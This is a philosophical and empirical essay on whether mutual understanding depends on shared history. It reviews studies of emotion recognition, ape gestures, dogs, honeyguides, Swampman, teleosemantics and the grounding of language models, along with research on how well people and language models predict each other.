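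Researchers have argued for decades about how well people recognise emotions across cultures. In a study published in 1971, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen told short stories to the Fore of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had seen few outsiders. Adults picked the face that fitted each story from three photographs. They mostly chose as Americans would have, although they did not reliably tell fear from surprise. Studies of voices have found similar results. Ćwiek and colleagues describe a study in which Himba villagers in Namibia heard English speakers express nine emotions without words. Choosing between two options each time, the villagers were right 62.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, and they did reliably better than chance on six of the nine emotions. A review of many such studies found that people recognised 25 emotions across cultures, but that they did best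 with their own culture and worse the more distant the other culture was.

Critics such as the psychologist James Russell have objected that people given a list of emotions learn from it what to look for. In 2014 Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba and American participants to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles by emotion. Without emotion words, the Americans made roughly the piles that Ekman's theory predicts and the Himba did not. With the words, both groups came closer to the prediction but still differed from each other. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found in 2016 that many Trobriand Islanders, in Papua New Guinea, saw the wide-eyed gasp that Americans call fear as a threat.

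Mistaking fear for a threat would matter a great deal in a real meeting. But in all these experiments, the person who made the face or sound was absent and could not correct a mistake. The experiments measure how much people can recognise without help. That is the hardest part of understanding a stranger, but people who meet usually have to do it only until one of them reacts.

### Gestures from other apes

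Humans and chimpanzees last shared a common ancestor six or seven million years ago. In *Towards a great ape dictionary*, Graham and Hobaiter (2023) tested whether people can still understand the gestures of chimpanzees and bonobos, humans' closest living relatives. They had earlier worked out the gestures' meanings by watching what makes an ape stop gesturing. For example, if an ape scratches itself loudly until another starts to groom it, the scratch means "groom me".

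In an online game, people watched 20 short videos of ten kinds of gesture and chose each meaning from four options. The 5,656 participants whose answers counted had no experience of working with primates. They were right 52 percent of the time from the video alone and 57 percent when a line of text described what had been going on, against 25 percent for guessing. They beat chance on every gesture except shaking an object, which apes use to ask for sex, to ask for grooming or to drive another ape away. (Over 11,000 others gave up before the end. If they were the ones who found it hard, the scores are too high.)

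One explanation is that humans inherited knowledge of the gestures from an ancestor shared with chimpanzees and bonobos. Those two species share about 90 percent of their gestures, and *Bonobo and chimpanzee gestures overlap extensively in meaning* (Graham, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2018) found that the meanings largely match too. Children of one or two use more than 50 gestures from the ape repertoire before they can talk. But people may also work the meanings out, because they have similar bodies and want similar things from each other, or because a gesture looks like the action being requested. A push, for example, is a fairly clear request to move in that direction. Graham and Hobaiter leave the question open. The failure with the shaken object fits the second explanation a little better, since shaking an object looks like none of the three things it is used to request. However, a gesture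 with three meanings would be hard to understand under either explanation.

Kuleshova and colleagues repeated this experiment too, with 202 people who typed their own answers. Most answers had nothing to do with what the ape wanted, and knowing the context did not help. People did best with requests for sex, for food and to be left alone. So people rarely work out an ape's meaning on their own, though they can pick it from a short list.

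There is less evidence about how well apes understand human gestures. *Orangutans’ Comprehension of Zoo Keepers’ Communicative Signals* found that two zoo orangutans responded better to their keepers' gestures than to their words. Because the study tested only two animals, with keepers they knew, it provides little evidence about the role of ancestry.

### Pointing for dogs and wolves

Dogs are much more distantly related to humans than apes are, with a common ancestor perhaps 90 million years ago, but they are very good at following human pointing. In the standard test, a person hides food under one of two bowls and points to it. In *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002), Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs follow such cues better than either chimpanzees or wolves, and that even puppies with little human contact do well. They proposed that dogs had evolved the skill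 while living with people.

Critics suspected that dogs follow pointing better than wolves only because they have had more practice. Monique Udell and colleagues (2008) found that adult wolves who were used to people followed pointing better than shelter dogs did. Later studies therefore tested very young animals. Emily Bray and colleagues (2021) tested 375 retriever puppies at about eight weeks old, and the puppies chose the right container roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. They did not improve during the test, so they had not learned the skill from it. About 40 percent of the variation between puppies was genetic. Hannah Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared dog puppies with wolf puppies that people had hand-reared from soon after birth. The wolves had spent more time with people than the dogs had, but 17 of 31 dogs reliably followed the pointing and none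 of 26 wolves did.

This is good evidence that domestication made a difference. But the wolves' ancestry only slowed their learning and did not prevent it. Zsófia Virányi and colleagues (2008) found that hand-reared wolves that ignored a brief pointing gesture from a distance at four months old could match untrained pet dogs after several months of training.

Domestication is also an unusual kind of shared history, because it does not depend on common ancestry. It made dogs ready to respond to what people do with their hands, even though dogs have no hands themselves. Two species can therefore coordinate without being alike. When a person points, the dog may think the person is telling it something, or it may just find it useful to follow hands.

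### Birds that answer a local call

The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, eats beeswax. It finds bees' nests but has trouble getting into them. In parts of Africa, a honeyguide will approach people, chatter at them and fly from tree to tree towards a nest. The people smoke out the bees, break the nest open and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. The last common ancestor of people and birds lived over 300 million years ago.

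Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique also call the birds, with a loud trill followed by a grunt. For *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg walked through the bush playing recordings of either this call or other human and animal sounds. The call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from 33 to 66 percent, and the chance of being led to a nest from 16 to 54 percent. So the birds treated the call as a sign that somebody was looking for honey, rather than just reacting to human noise.

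The Hadza of Tanzania call honeyguides with a melodious whistle, while the Yao of Mozambique use a trill. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Brian Wood played both calls in both places. Honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the whistle as when they heard the trill. In Mozambique, they were almost twice as likely to respond to the trill. The sounds carried equally well, so the birds have probably learned the call used by the people who live near them.

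Honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so the chicks never know their parents and are unlikely to learn guiding from them. They presumably inherit some tendency to guide and learn locally which people are worth guiding. A Yao hunter and a honeyguide that have never met can then cooperate because each has learned what to expect from partners of that kind, much as two eye doctors from different continents can talk about a retina. But a Yao hunter who moved to Tanzania would do better to learn to whistle, because honeyguides there are used to hunters who whistle.

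The bird and the hunter anticipate and rely on each other. If mutual understanding needed only this, they would have it. These experiments don't address whether the bird grasps that the hunter means anything by the call, or whether it understands why he wants the nest.

### What gets lost with distance

People can recognize excitement even in species only distantly related to them. Piera Filippi and colleagues (2017) played pairs of calls from nine species, including a frog, an alligator, a raven and a pig, to 75 speakers of English, German or Mandarin. For every species, the listeners identified the call from the more excited animal more often than chance would predict. This may simply be because excitement changes the voices of animals with lungs and throats in similar ways. Distantly related species can also coordinate to get something they both want, such as a bees' nest, as long as at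 least one of them can learn or inherit the right signal.

When agents have less in common, they seem to lose the details of each other's meaning before the general sense. People listening to a stranger's invented sounds could often tell whether a sound meant an action or an animal, but seldom which one, and the same was true of gestures from apes. Names for emotions carry over less well between groups than a general sense of how worked up somebody is. Judging by pairs of autistic and non-autistic people, rapport can suffer even between people with nearly the same past.

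Recent shared history can matter more for coordination than ancient shared history. Honeyguides respond better to local hunters than to foreign ones, although both groups are equally distantly related to the birds, and after a few months of training, wolves performed as well as untrained dogs.

The only clear examples of fuller understanding, in which each party grasps what the other means and why it acts, are between people. These examples don't show that such understanding depends on common descent, because no other living species has a human language, and species more distantly related to people usually also differ more from them in their brains, senses and ways of life. If a person and a honeyguide fail to understand each other, we can't tell whether the cause is their separate ancestry or the bird's lack of language.

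Comparing species also never reaches a case with no shared history, because biologists think that all known living things descend from a common ancestor. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, probably a small worm-like animal, lived more than 500 million years ago. Most of what makes either of them clever has evolved since, but both inherited nerve cells and a need to eat. A keeper relies on that shared need when she holds out a crab for an octopus to take.

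## Whether a built system lacks the history that matters

A keeper and an octopus share a very distant ancestor. Philosophers have had to invent examples of creatures with no past at all. The best known is Swampman, from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987).

### A man without a past

Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree beside him. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp and seems to greet Davidson's friends, who can't tell the difference. It moves into his house and carries on writing about radical interpretation.

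Davidson thinks his copy, Swampman, still differs from him. The copy can't recognise Davidson's friends, since it has never met them, and it can't remember the house. It also doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word, which Davidson picked up among houses and people who talked about them. He can't see how the copy could mean anything by its sounds, or have any thoughts.

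In the same paper, Davidson points out that two patches of skin can be in exactly the same condition although only one is sunburnt, because sunburn has to come from the sun. He thinks that a thought's causes are similarly part of what makes it about a particular thing. On this view, no test of what Swampman can do would reveal what he lacks.

But Swampman lacks any past of his own, while the argument against machines requires a shared past. A Martian who learned her word for houses from other Martians, among Martian houses, could meet Davidson's requirement without having shared anything with a human being. Swampman also has Davidson's exact molecular structure, which he got by chance. If shared structure just means likeness, he is a wildly improbable counterexample to the premise that shared structure comes only from shared history. A defender of the premise has to say that the right kind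 of structure includes meaning, and that an exact copy can lack meaning.

### Why meaning might depend on the past

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, the best-known defenders of teleosemantics, gave reasons to think that a built system lacks the history that matters. Teleosemantics is the view that a state's meaning depends on what selection or learning favoured it for doing.

Their main concern was how a state could be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't misrepresent fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a representation has to be able to misrepresent, and that a causal link alone doesn't allow for that. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, uses a stock philosophical example, a frog that catches flies with its tongue but also snaps at pellets. If the frog's brain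 state meant whatever caused it, the state would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right every time.

The frog's evolutionary history gives us a standard for saying that it is wrong about the pellet. Its ancestors survived because this state led them to flies, so the state's job is to detect flies, and it fails when it responds to the pellet. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan applied this idea to beliefs as well as to hearts and eyes. A heart too diseased to pump still has the job of pumping, because hearts exist now only because earlier hearts pumped. She also imagined an accidental double of a person and concluded that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history.

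Dretske gave more weight to what an individual learns. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar for food when it hears a tone. Something in its brain responded to the tone from the start, and the food gave that response control over the pressing because the response occurred with the tone. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that this is how meaning comes to explain what an animal does. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he imagined lightning turning a heap of scrap into a copy of his old Toyota. If the copy's fuel gauge didn't move as the tank emptied, it wouldn't be broken, because nothing had ever given it the function of showing how much fuel there was.

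On Dretske's account, Swampman can start to acquire the history he lacks as soon as he learns something. If he lives in the house long enough, he may come to mean something by "house". So even a theory that makes history essential doesn't permanently exclude a newcomer.

On these theories, it is also hard to say exactly what a state's job is. The frog's ancestors caught things that were flies, that were food, and that were small, dark and moving. Millikan thinks the frog's state means food, while Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, thinks it means something small, dark and moving. The same difficulty arises with machines.

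### In Swampman's defence

Many people think that Swampman has thoughts. If he winces, says his head hurts and looks for the aspirin, denying that he has thoughts seems perverse. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that such intuitions shouldn't decide the matter. David Papineau compares their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, which nobody could refute by imagining a different liquid that looked like water. Neander gives the example of a "swampcow", which many people would hesitate to call a cow because it has no cow ancestors. Davidson himself later wrote that Swampman embarrassed him, because he distrusted thought experiments about conditions that never arise. Anyone who shares his distrust should also be wary of using Swampman to argue that machines lack thoughts.

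Another reply is that Swampman's history doesn't matter, only how he works now. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a thought is about water if water would cause it in the right way, and water would have the same effects on Swampman as on anybody else. Fodor then had to explain error without appealing to history. He proposed that pellets set off the frog's state only because flies do, whereas flies would set it off even if pellets didn't. Critics doubt that this works in every case, but it shows that history isn't the only possible source of a standard of correctness.

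A reply closer to Davidson's own work is that other people could interpret Swampman. If the interpreter who worked out Kurt's German tried her method on Swampman, her interpretation would be as good as any she could have given of Davidson. To deny that Swampman means anything, Davidson has to say that her method has failed, even though she could discover the failure only by learning about the lightning.

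Swampman's friends would also predict him as well as ever. If one of them arranges to meet him at the station at six, he will be there. Davidson has to say that she hasn't understood him, because he didn't mean anything by agreeing to come. Whether a speaker means something is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can work it out. The clay tablets in Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, presumably mean something, but nobody can read them. If Davidson is right, Swampman is the opposite case, because people interpret his words well enough to predict him even though the words mean nothing. Mutual understanding requires both a meaning and someone who grasps it, but people can predict what a speaker will do even if he means nothing by his words.

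### Training as a kind of selection

Language models arise through training rather than by chance. Training adjusts billions of numbers in them over a very long series of trials, keeping changes that improve the results. The question is whether this process is enough like evolution or learning to give the models' internal states meaning.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, never to anything in the world. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models process lists of numbers, or vectors, rather than symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the models' version the vector grounding problem. They find that writers use "grounding" for five different things.

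| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the same mind's representations of seeing, touching or doing |
| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, it requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world, and to have a history of selection or learning that gave it the function of carrying that information.

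Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can meet the first requirement. People write about dogs partly because of what dogs do, so a model trained on their writing has an indirect causal link to dogs. Most people's links to quarks are also indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few colour words and the numerical codes screens use to display them. GPT-3, released in 2020, could then give fairly accurate codes for other colours. It had apparently learned from text alone how colours relate to one another.

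Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning, the further training that makes a text predictor into an assistant, can meet the second requirement. In a common form of fine-tuning, people compare the model's answers, and training reinforces whatever produced the better ones. If the raters prefer accurate answers, the internal states that survive training do so partly because they carry information about the world. In a blog post on the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict the next legal move in a board game have developed internal states that track the pieces' positions and affect which moves the models predict.

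A camera or a robot body would not solve the problem on its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth, and a model that learns to predict millions of these recordings. The model would connect words with sights and movements as richly as possible, but it would still have only recordings, and in their view it too would need the right history.

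Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not trying to show that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the point of grounding is in that case. Grounding would matter for mutual understanding because it would give the other party something to understand, which Davidson's Swampman doesn't provide.

### What training selects for

Cojocariu observes that a frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, whereas human raters judge a model, so the model's connection to the world derives from theirs. But the fact that people do the selecting can't be enough to support this objection. Shepherds have bred and trained dogs for centuries, and a sheepdog's ability to keep track of sheep is surely its own.

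A stronger version of the objection is that a shepherd can see where the sheep went, while a rater comparing answers about medieval tax law may have no idea which is true and may choose the one that sounds better. Training then favours states that track what raters find convincing. This resembles the frog's problem, because true answers and convincing ones overlap much as flies and small dark moving things do. The case for grounding is stronger when the outcome doesn't depend on opinion, as when developers train models on programming tasks, where the code either passes its tests or doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems that control robots, where training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully.

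Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that fine-tuning matters so much, arguing that it mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged, since earlier models handled meaning in similar ways without it. This would be a serious objection if selection had to create the states, but selection can also give an existing state a function by keeping it. Feathers, for example, probably evolved for warmth or display, and selection later kept them for flight.

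A different history might give a model different concepts. Fuchs (2022), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an image classifier that correctly identified cows in all sorts of positions but classified a cow on a beach as a ship, because its training images showed cows only in meadows and fields. He concludes that it had never recognised a cow. A teleosemanticist could say that its training had given it a concept nearer to "cow in a field". Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly "alien" in this way, even though people wrote the text the models were trained on. If so, a person and a model could use the same word for slightly different things until an unusual case revealed the difference. That is an obstacle to understanding, but people face it with each other too, and they deal with it by asking and correcting.

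### Meaning from outside the head

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Like Davidson, they are externalists: they hold that what a speaker means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Their main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which turns down a woman's mortgage application because her credit risk is too high. They ask whether the program's output is really about her risk or the bank's staff just read it that way.

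Cappelen and Dever argue that existing theories of meaning include features that belong only to human speakers. On Saul Kripke's account of names, for example, someone names a thing, and each later speaker intends to use the name as the person they heard it from did. SmartCredit has no such intentions. But a more abstract version of the theory would require only an initial link to the thing followed by the right kind of connection to it, and training can provide both. The output could then be about credit risk even if nobody can follow the calculation that produced it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they go much further and argue that language models have beliefs, desires and understanding.

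If meaning depends on history, Swampman's words have no meaning, but a trained system's words can, because the system has a history. Anyone defending the fourth premise therefore has to explain why that history is the wrong kind, since they can't claim that a built system has none.

### Whether borrowed grounding is enough

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person can consult what others have written and interpret it, or can put the question to a model and interpret the output. For someone in situation h, they call the claims that reliable sources would support P_human(h), and those that the user gets from the model P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if:

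P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An answer is sound in this sense if the sources support every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. If a customer asks a payment company's chatbot for computer code and it supplies code that works, the answer still fails the test, because nothing in the company's customer-service material supports it.

Floridi and colleagues argue that people give words meaning by perceiving things, handling them and being accountable for what they say about them. In their diagram, an arrow labelled "experience" runs from people to the world, but no such arrow starts from the model, and the user does all the interpreting. A model learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France. It has inherited the results of people's work, "but inheritance is not possession". Floridi and colleagues apply this to Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that even if a model's states track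 the world, they depend on connections that people made.

The formula doesn't establish this conclusion, since it only compares sets of claims, and the arrow's absence is an assumption. The conclusion therefore depends on the argument from human experience. That argument identifies a real difference, because somebody who has learned about Paris only from books has still seen other cities. The blind man waiting to cross the road has learned about green lights from other people, but he has direct experience of kerbs and traffic. A model that learns only from text depends on people for everything it learns, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference from animals.

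It is less clear whether the difference is permanent. Floridi and colleagues say that even present-day robots lack grounding, because they process digital representations of what their sensors detect and don't experience the world as people do. But an eye also turns light into signals. If a robot that sees a cup, reaches for it and learns from dropping it is still only processing representations, then it lacks experience, rather than contact with the world or a history of dealing with it, and more training of the same kind wouldn't supply that experience.

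### A culture known from its writings

A model that has learned from millions of books, letters and arguments might be said to have a cultural history, even if that history comes second hand from people.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue instead that a large model is less like an intelligent agent than like writing, print or a library, which let people use what others have found out. They also compare it to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a mass of detail to something people can act on. A price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a harvest without anyone having to ask them. On this view, somebody who learns from a chatbot how to mourn at a Jewish funeral has learned it from the people who wrote about such funerals, and the chatbot itself has no Jewish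 past.

The comparison to a bookshelf explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't settle whether a person can have an understanding with the model itself. A bookshelf can't ask a reader which funeral she is going to, remember that it is her uncle's and change its advice. A technology that does these things takes part in the exchange in a way that print doesn't, even if all its knowledge came from other people.

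Writers also leave out much of what they can assume readers share, so text contains least about the experiences people have most in common. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme noted that "murdered" appears far more often than "exhaled" in text from the web, even though exhaling is much more common than murder. A model can infer some of what writers leave out, as GPT-3 did with colours, but it has to infer what a child learns from experience.

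An upbringing also teaches differently from a record. A girl who takes the biggest slice of cake sees her grandmother's face and learns that some things matter to people she loves. Fine-tuning also corrects a model's behaviour, but the raters are strangers who compare answers, and the model doesn't have to live with them. So the model can learn the customs, and perhaps the reasons for them, without the relationships in which people come to care about those customs.

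Not having grown up among a group of people can't by itself rule out understanding them. A historian of Elizabethan England knows its people only through what they left behind, yet she may understand a widow's letter from 1590 very well. But she has been cold, afraid and perhaps bereaved herself, and she draws on this when she reads the letter. The model has the letter but none of these experiences, so the argument depends on what being alive contributes to understanding.

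### Fuchs on life and understanding

Fuchs thinks it contributes everything. His argument runs as follows:

1. A living thing has to keep its own body within certain limits, for example of warmth, water and energy. Biologists call this homeostasis.
2. Consciousness exists in the first place to help with this, in the form of hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure.
3. These feelings give a creature a bodily sense of being alive, and thinking and every other higher ability depend on that.
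4. Electronic systems can't reproduce these living processes.
5. They therefore experience nothing, and without experience they can't think or understand.

Fuchs concludes that a computer has no purposes of its own. People use a clock to tell the time, but the clock doesn't know what time it is. Similarly, a guided bomb has a target only for the person who fires it. Problems exist only for someone who is trying to achieve something, so a computer never has a problem to solve. Fuchs even denies that machines learn. Applied to the café, his argument implies that nothing is at stake for the chatbot when the woman asks for tea. It has never been thirsty, so it can't share her reason for asking.

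Davidson would exclude Swampman because he has no past, but Swampman is alive and gets hungry, so he meets Fuchs's main condition. A robot that had worked in a café for thirty years would have a long history with its customers, but Fuchs would still say that it understood none of them, because it is not alive. Fuchs's requirement of life is therefore separate from Davidson's requirement of history, and no amount of shared history could satisfy it.

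The argument is weakest where it moves from the second and third steps to the last. Feelings may well have begun as a way of keeping animals alive, and human thought may still depend on them, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way to have a point of view. Fuchs relies on John Searle's arguments against thinking computers. Searle thought that running a program could never produce understanding, but he also thought it an open, empirical question whether some chemistry unlike the brain's could. Fuchs repeats Searle's remark that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. Most people would say, though, that a simulated chess game is a chess game. Fuchs would disagree, since he says that a chess computer doesn't know it is playing. The two sides dispute whether simulated understanding would be real understanding.

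### Robots that nobody noticed

In his answer to Fuchs, the philosopher Sebastian Sunday Grève accepts that a mind like a human one requires the human form of life. But he takes Wittgenstein's "form of life" to mean an extensive pattern of activity that includes what happens before and after each part. If a man sits in his room for a minute hoping that a friend will bring him some money, he is hoping only because of what surrounds that minute, including the friendship and the institution of money. People found this pattern in living things, but Sunday Grève thinks something that isn't alive could show it too.

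Sunday Grève imagines a history in which human beings and humanoid robots have always lived side by side. The robots sweat, sleep, get drunk, go through puberty and have children, and perhaps only their brains differ from those of humans. For thousands of years nobody discovers the difference. By the time somebody does, both groups have been applying words such as "pain" and "hope" to each other for as long as the words have existed. He argues that neither group would then have a good reason to decide that the other had never felt anything.

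Sunday Grève adds that our own words for the mind developed while people knew almost nothing about brains, so they are like the words in his story in the relevant respect. Suppose a friend's head springs open over dinner and reveals wires, and the friend calmly starts to explain. Sunday Grève doubts you would conclude that your friend had never had a mind. He thinks much of the resistance to the idea of thinking machines comes from people's bias towards their own kind, though he grants that a biased belief can still be true.

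Sunday Grève's story differs from the actual world in how people came to use the word "pain". People talked about gold for thousands of years without knowing its chemistry, but fool's gold was never gold, because it was chemically different from the things they had named. "Jade", however, turned out to cover two minerals that people had carved and traded under one name, and both still count as jade. In Sunday Grève's story "pain" is like "jade", since people applied it to both kinds from the beginning. In our history, everyone who taught or learned the word had a brain, so a robot that arrived tomorrow might be more like fool's gold. Sunday Grève would reply that nobody chose the word for what was inside people's heads. That is plausible for "hope", which shows in what people do over weeks, but less so for a sudden pain, which many people think someone can feel whatever their surroundings.

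Fuchs and Sunday Grève agree that understanding people the way people understand each other requires sharing their form of life. They disagree about whether only a living thing can do so. Fuchs holds that the form of life rests on needs a creature feels in its own body, so even a perfect imitation would lack the essential part. Sunday Grève takes it to be the whole pattern of what people do, so something that showed the whole pattern would not be an imitation.

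His robots also have nearly all the history that the argument against machines requires. They grow up, belong to the culture and spend their lives with human beings, and they lack only an evolutionary past. The story suggests that sharing the human form of life requires neither a human brain nor common descent, but it leaves open whether something could share it without having lived among people. A chatbot falls far short of his standard because it has no childhood, body or old age. Sunday Grève grants that engineers may seem more likely to build machines whose forms of life only resemble the human one. But he thinks that human enhancement and the demand for new technology strongly suggest that human and machine forms of life are converging.

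## How well people and language models understand each other

Sunday Grève's robots have lived among people for thousands of years, but language models have talked with the general public only since the early 2020s. Researchers have already measured how well models predict people, how well people predict models, and how well the two build common ground. Many of the best-known results are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 that newer systems have surpassed.

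### Predicting what people will choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary English, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out differently. They then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far.

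Each prediction's score was the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice. For participants left out of the training, Centaur gave that choice a probability of about 64 percent on average. The average was 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.) So Llama, which had learned mostly from text, already predicted people nearly as well as the specialised models. Centaur also worked on some unfamiliar experiments. Its training data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people better than the other models did when the story was about magic carpets.

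In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the data. When they removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best, it still beat the specialised models on all four. On two of them, it did so even when only the list of choices remained. They also replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. A model that followed the order should have stopped matching people's choices, but Centaur still beat the specialised models. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on cues such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

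The last test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. The person in the transcript doesn't always press J, so a sensible predictor would conclude that they were ignoring the order. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than without them, so it made some use of them. Using patterns in people's behaviour is a good way to anticipate them, as the cyclist does with bus drivers.

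Other critics tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes choices itself. Binz and colleagues had found that it did in three experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well but made systematically different choices itself. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's. *Science* reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people can recall about seven.

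*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism, and calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a good fit to people's choices does not show that a model works as the mind does. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind. But if they are right, Centaur predicts people without having their kind of mind, which counts against the premise that anticipation requires shared structure.

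Language models can also help predict people's choices without being fine-tuned on them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model reads examples of people's choices and writes short programs to explain them. The programs predicted people's choices at least as well as Centaur did. Like the cook who remembers that a guest dislikes salt, they describe what people do without having to behave that way themselves.

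In one experiment, participants had to predict what another player would do in economic games. Given the same task, Centaur was right 64 percent of the time when the other player was human and 35 percent when it was an artificial agent. The people in the original study had also found the artificial agent harder to predict. So training on human behaviour seems to have given Centaur the same difficulty people have in predicting agents that don't behave like humans.

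The newest model of this kind, Chiron, covers surveys and social science as well as laboratory games. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and tested it on records of 288,307 people. By their own evaluation, it estimates the size of experimental effects with 82 to 94 percent less error. A model can therefore predict people on average without having grown up with them, but the data are mostly short answers and key presses, and predicting what a particular person will say about a family event is a different task.

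### Reasoning about what people believe

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review early results from language models on psychologists' false-belief tests. In one study GPT-4 matched people on these tests and beat them at recognising irony. But the standard tests were probably in its training data, so it could have been repeating answers it had seen.

In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the tests slightly. In one of the original tests, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. He concluded that these models probably did not understand other minds.

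Two years later, Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for example that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. In those cases, the models had apparently missed the fact about the bag and could work out the person's belief once they were told it. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that the fact was hard to infer for a system that had never seen a transparent bag. If so, the models failed because they lacked experience, but a sentence of explanation was enough to correct the error.

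According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), the leading models now often pass short false-belief tests but do worse than people on tests with longer stories and more characters. The models' scores rose substantially when a separate program kept track of where everything was and who had moved it. That suggests that many of their remaining mistakes come from losing track of events, and fewer from confusing what is true with what a character believes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are less affected by changes to the questions.

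All these tests are about characters in a story. A model that correctly predicts where Sally will look for her marble may still fail to detect that the user has misunderstood its last answer.

### Predicting what models will do

People also have trouble understanding language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They showed people a question and whether a person or model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

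The judgements were consistent enough for a computer program to predict them, but they worked better for people than for models. Somebody who can follow a proof in number theory can nearly always count the r's in "strawberry", but models of that period often couldn't. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it, because its earlier successes had led people to trust it with ones it got wrong.

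Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people make such mistakes because they judge a model by what is hard for humans. If it fails at something easy, they conclude that it is bad at everything. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, potential users saw equally unhelpful answers, but lost more trust when an answer was unlike one a person might have given. They relied on their own reactions and were misled, as simulation theory would expect.

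Fluent answers can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's judgements improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal probabilities, so much of the information they had lacked was already in the model.

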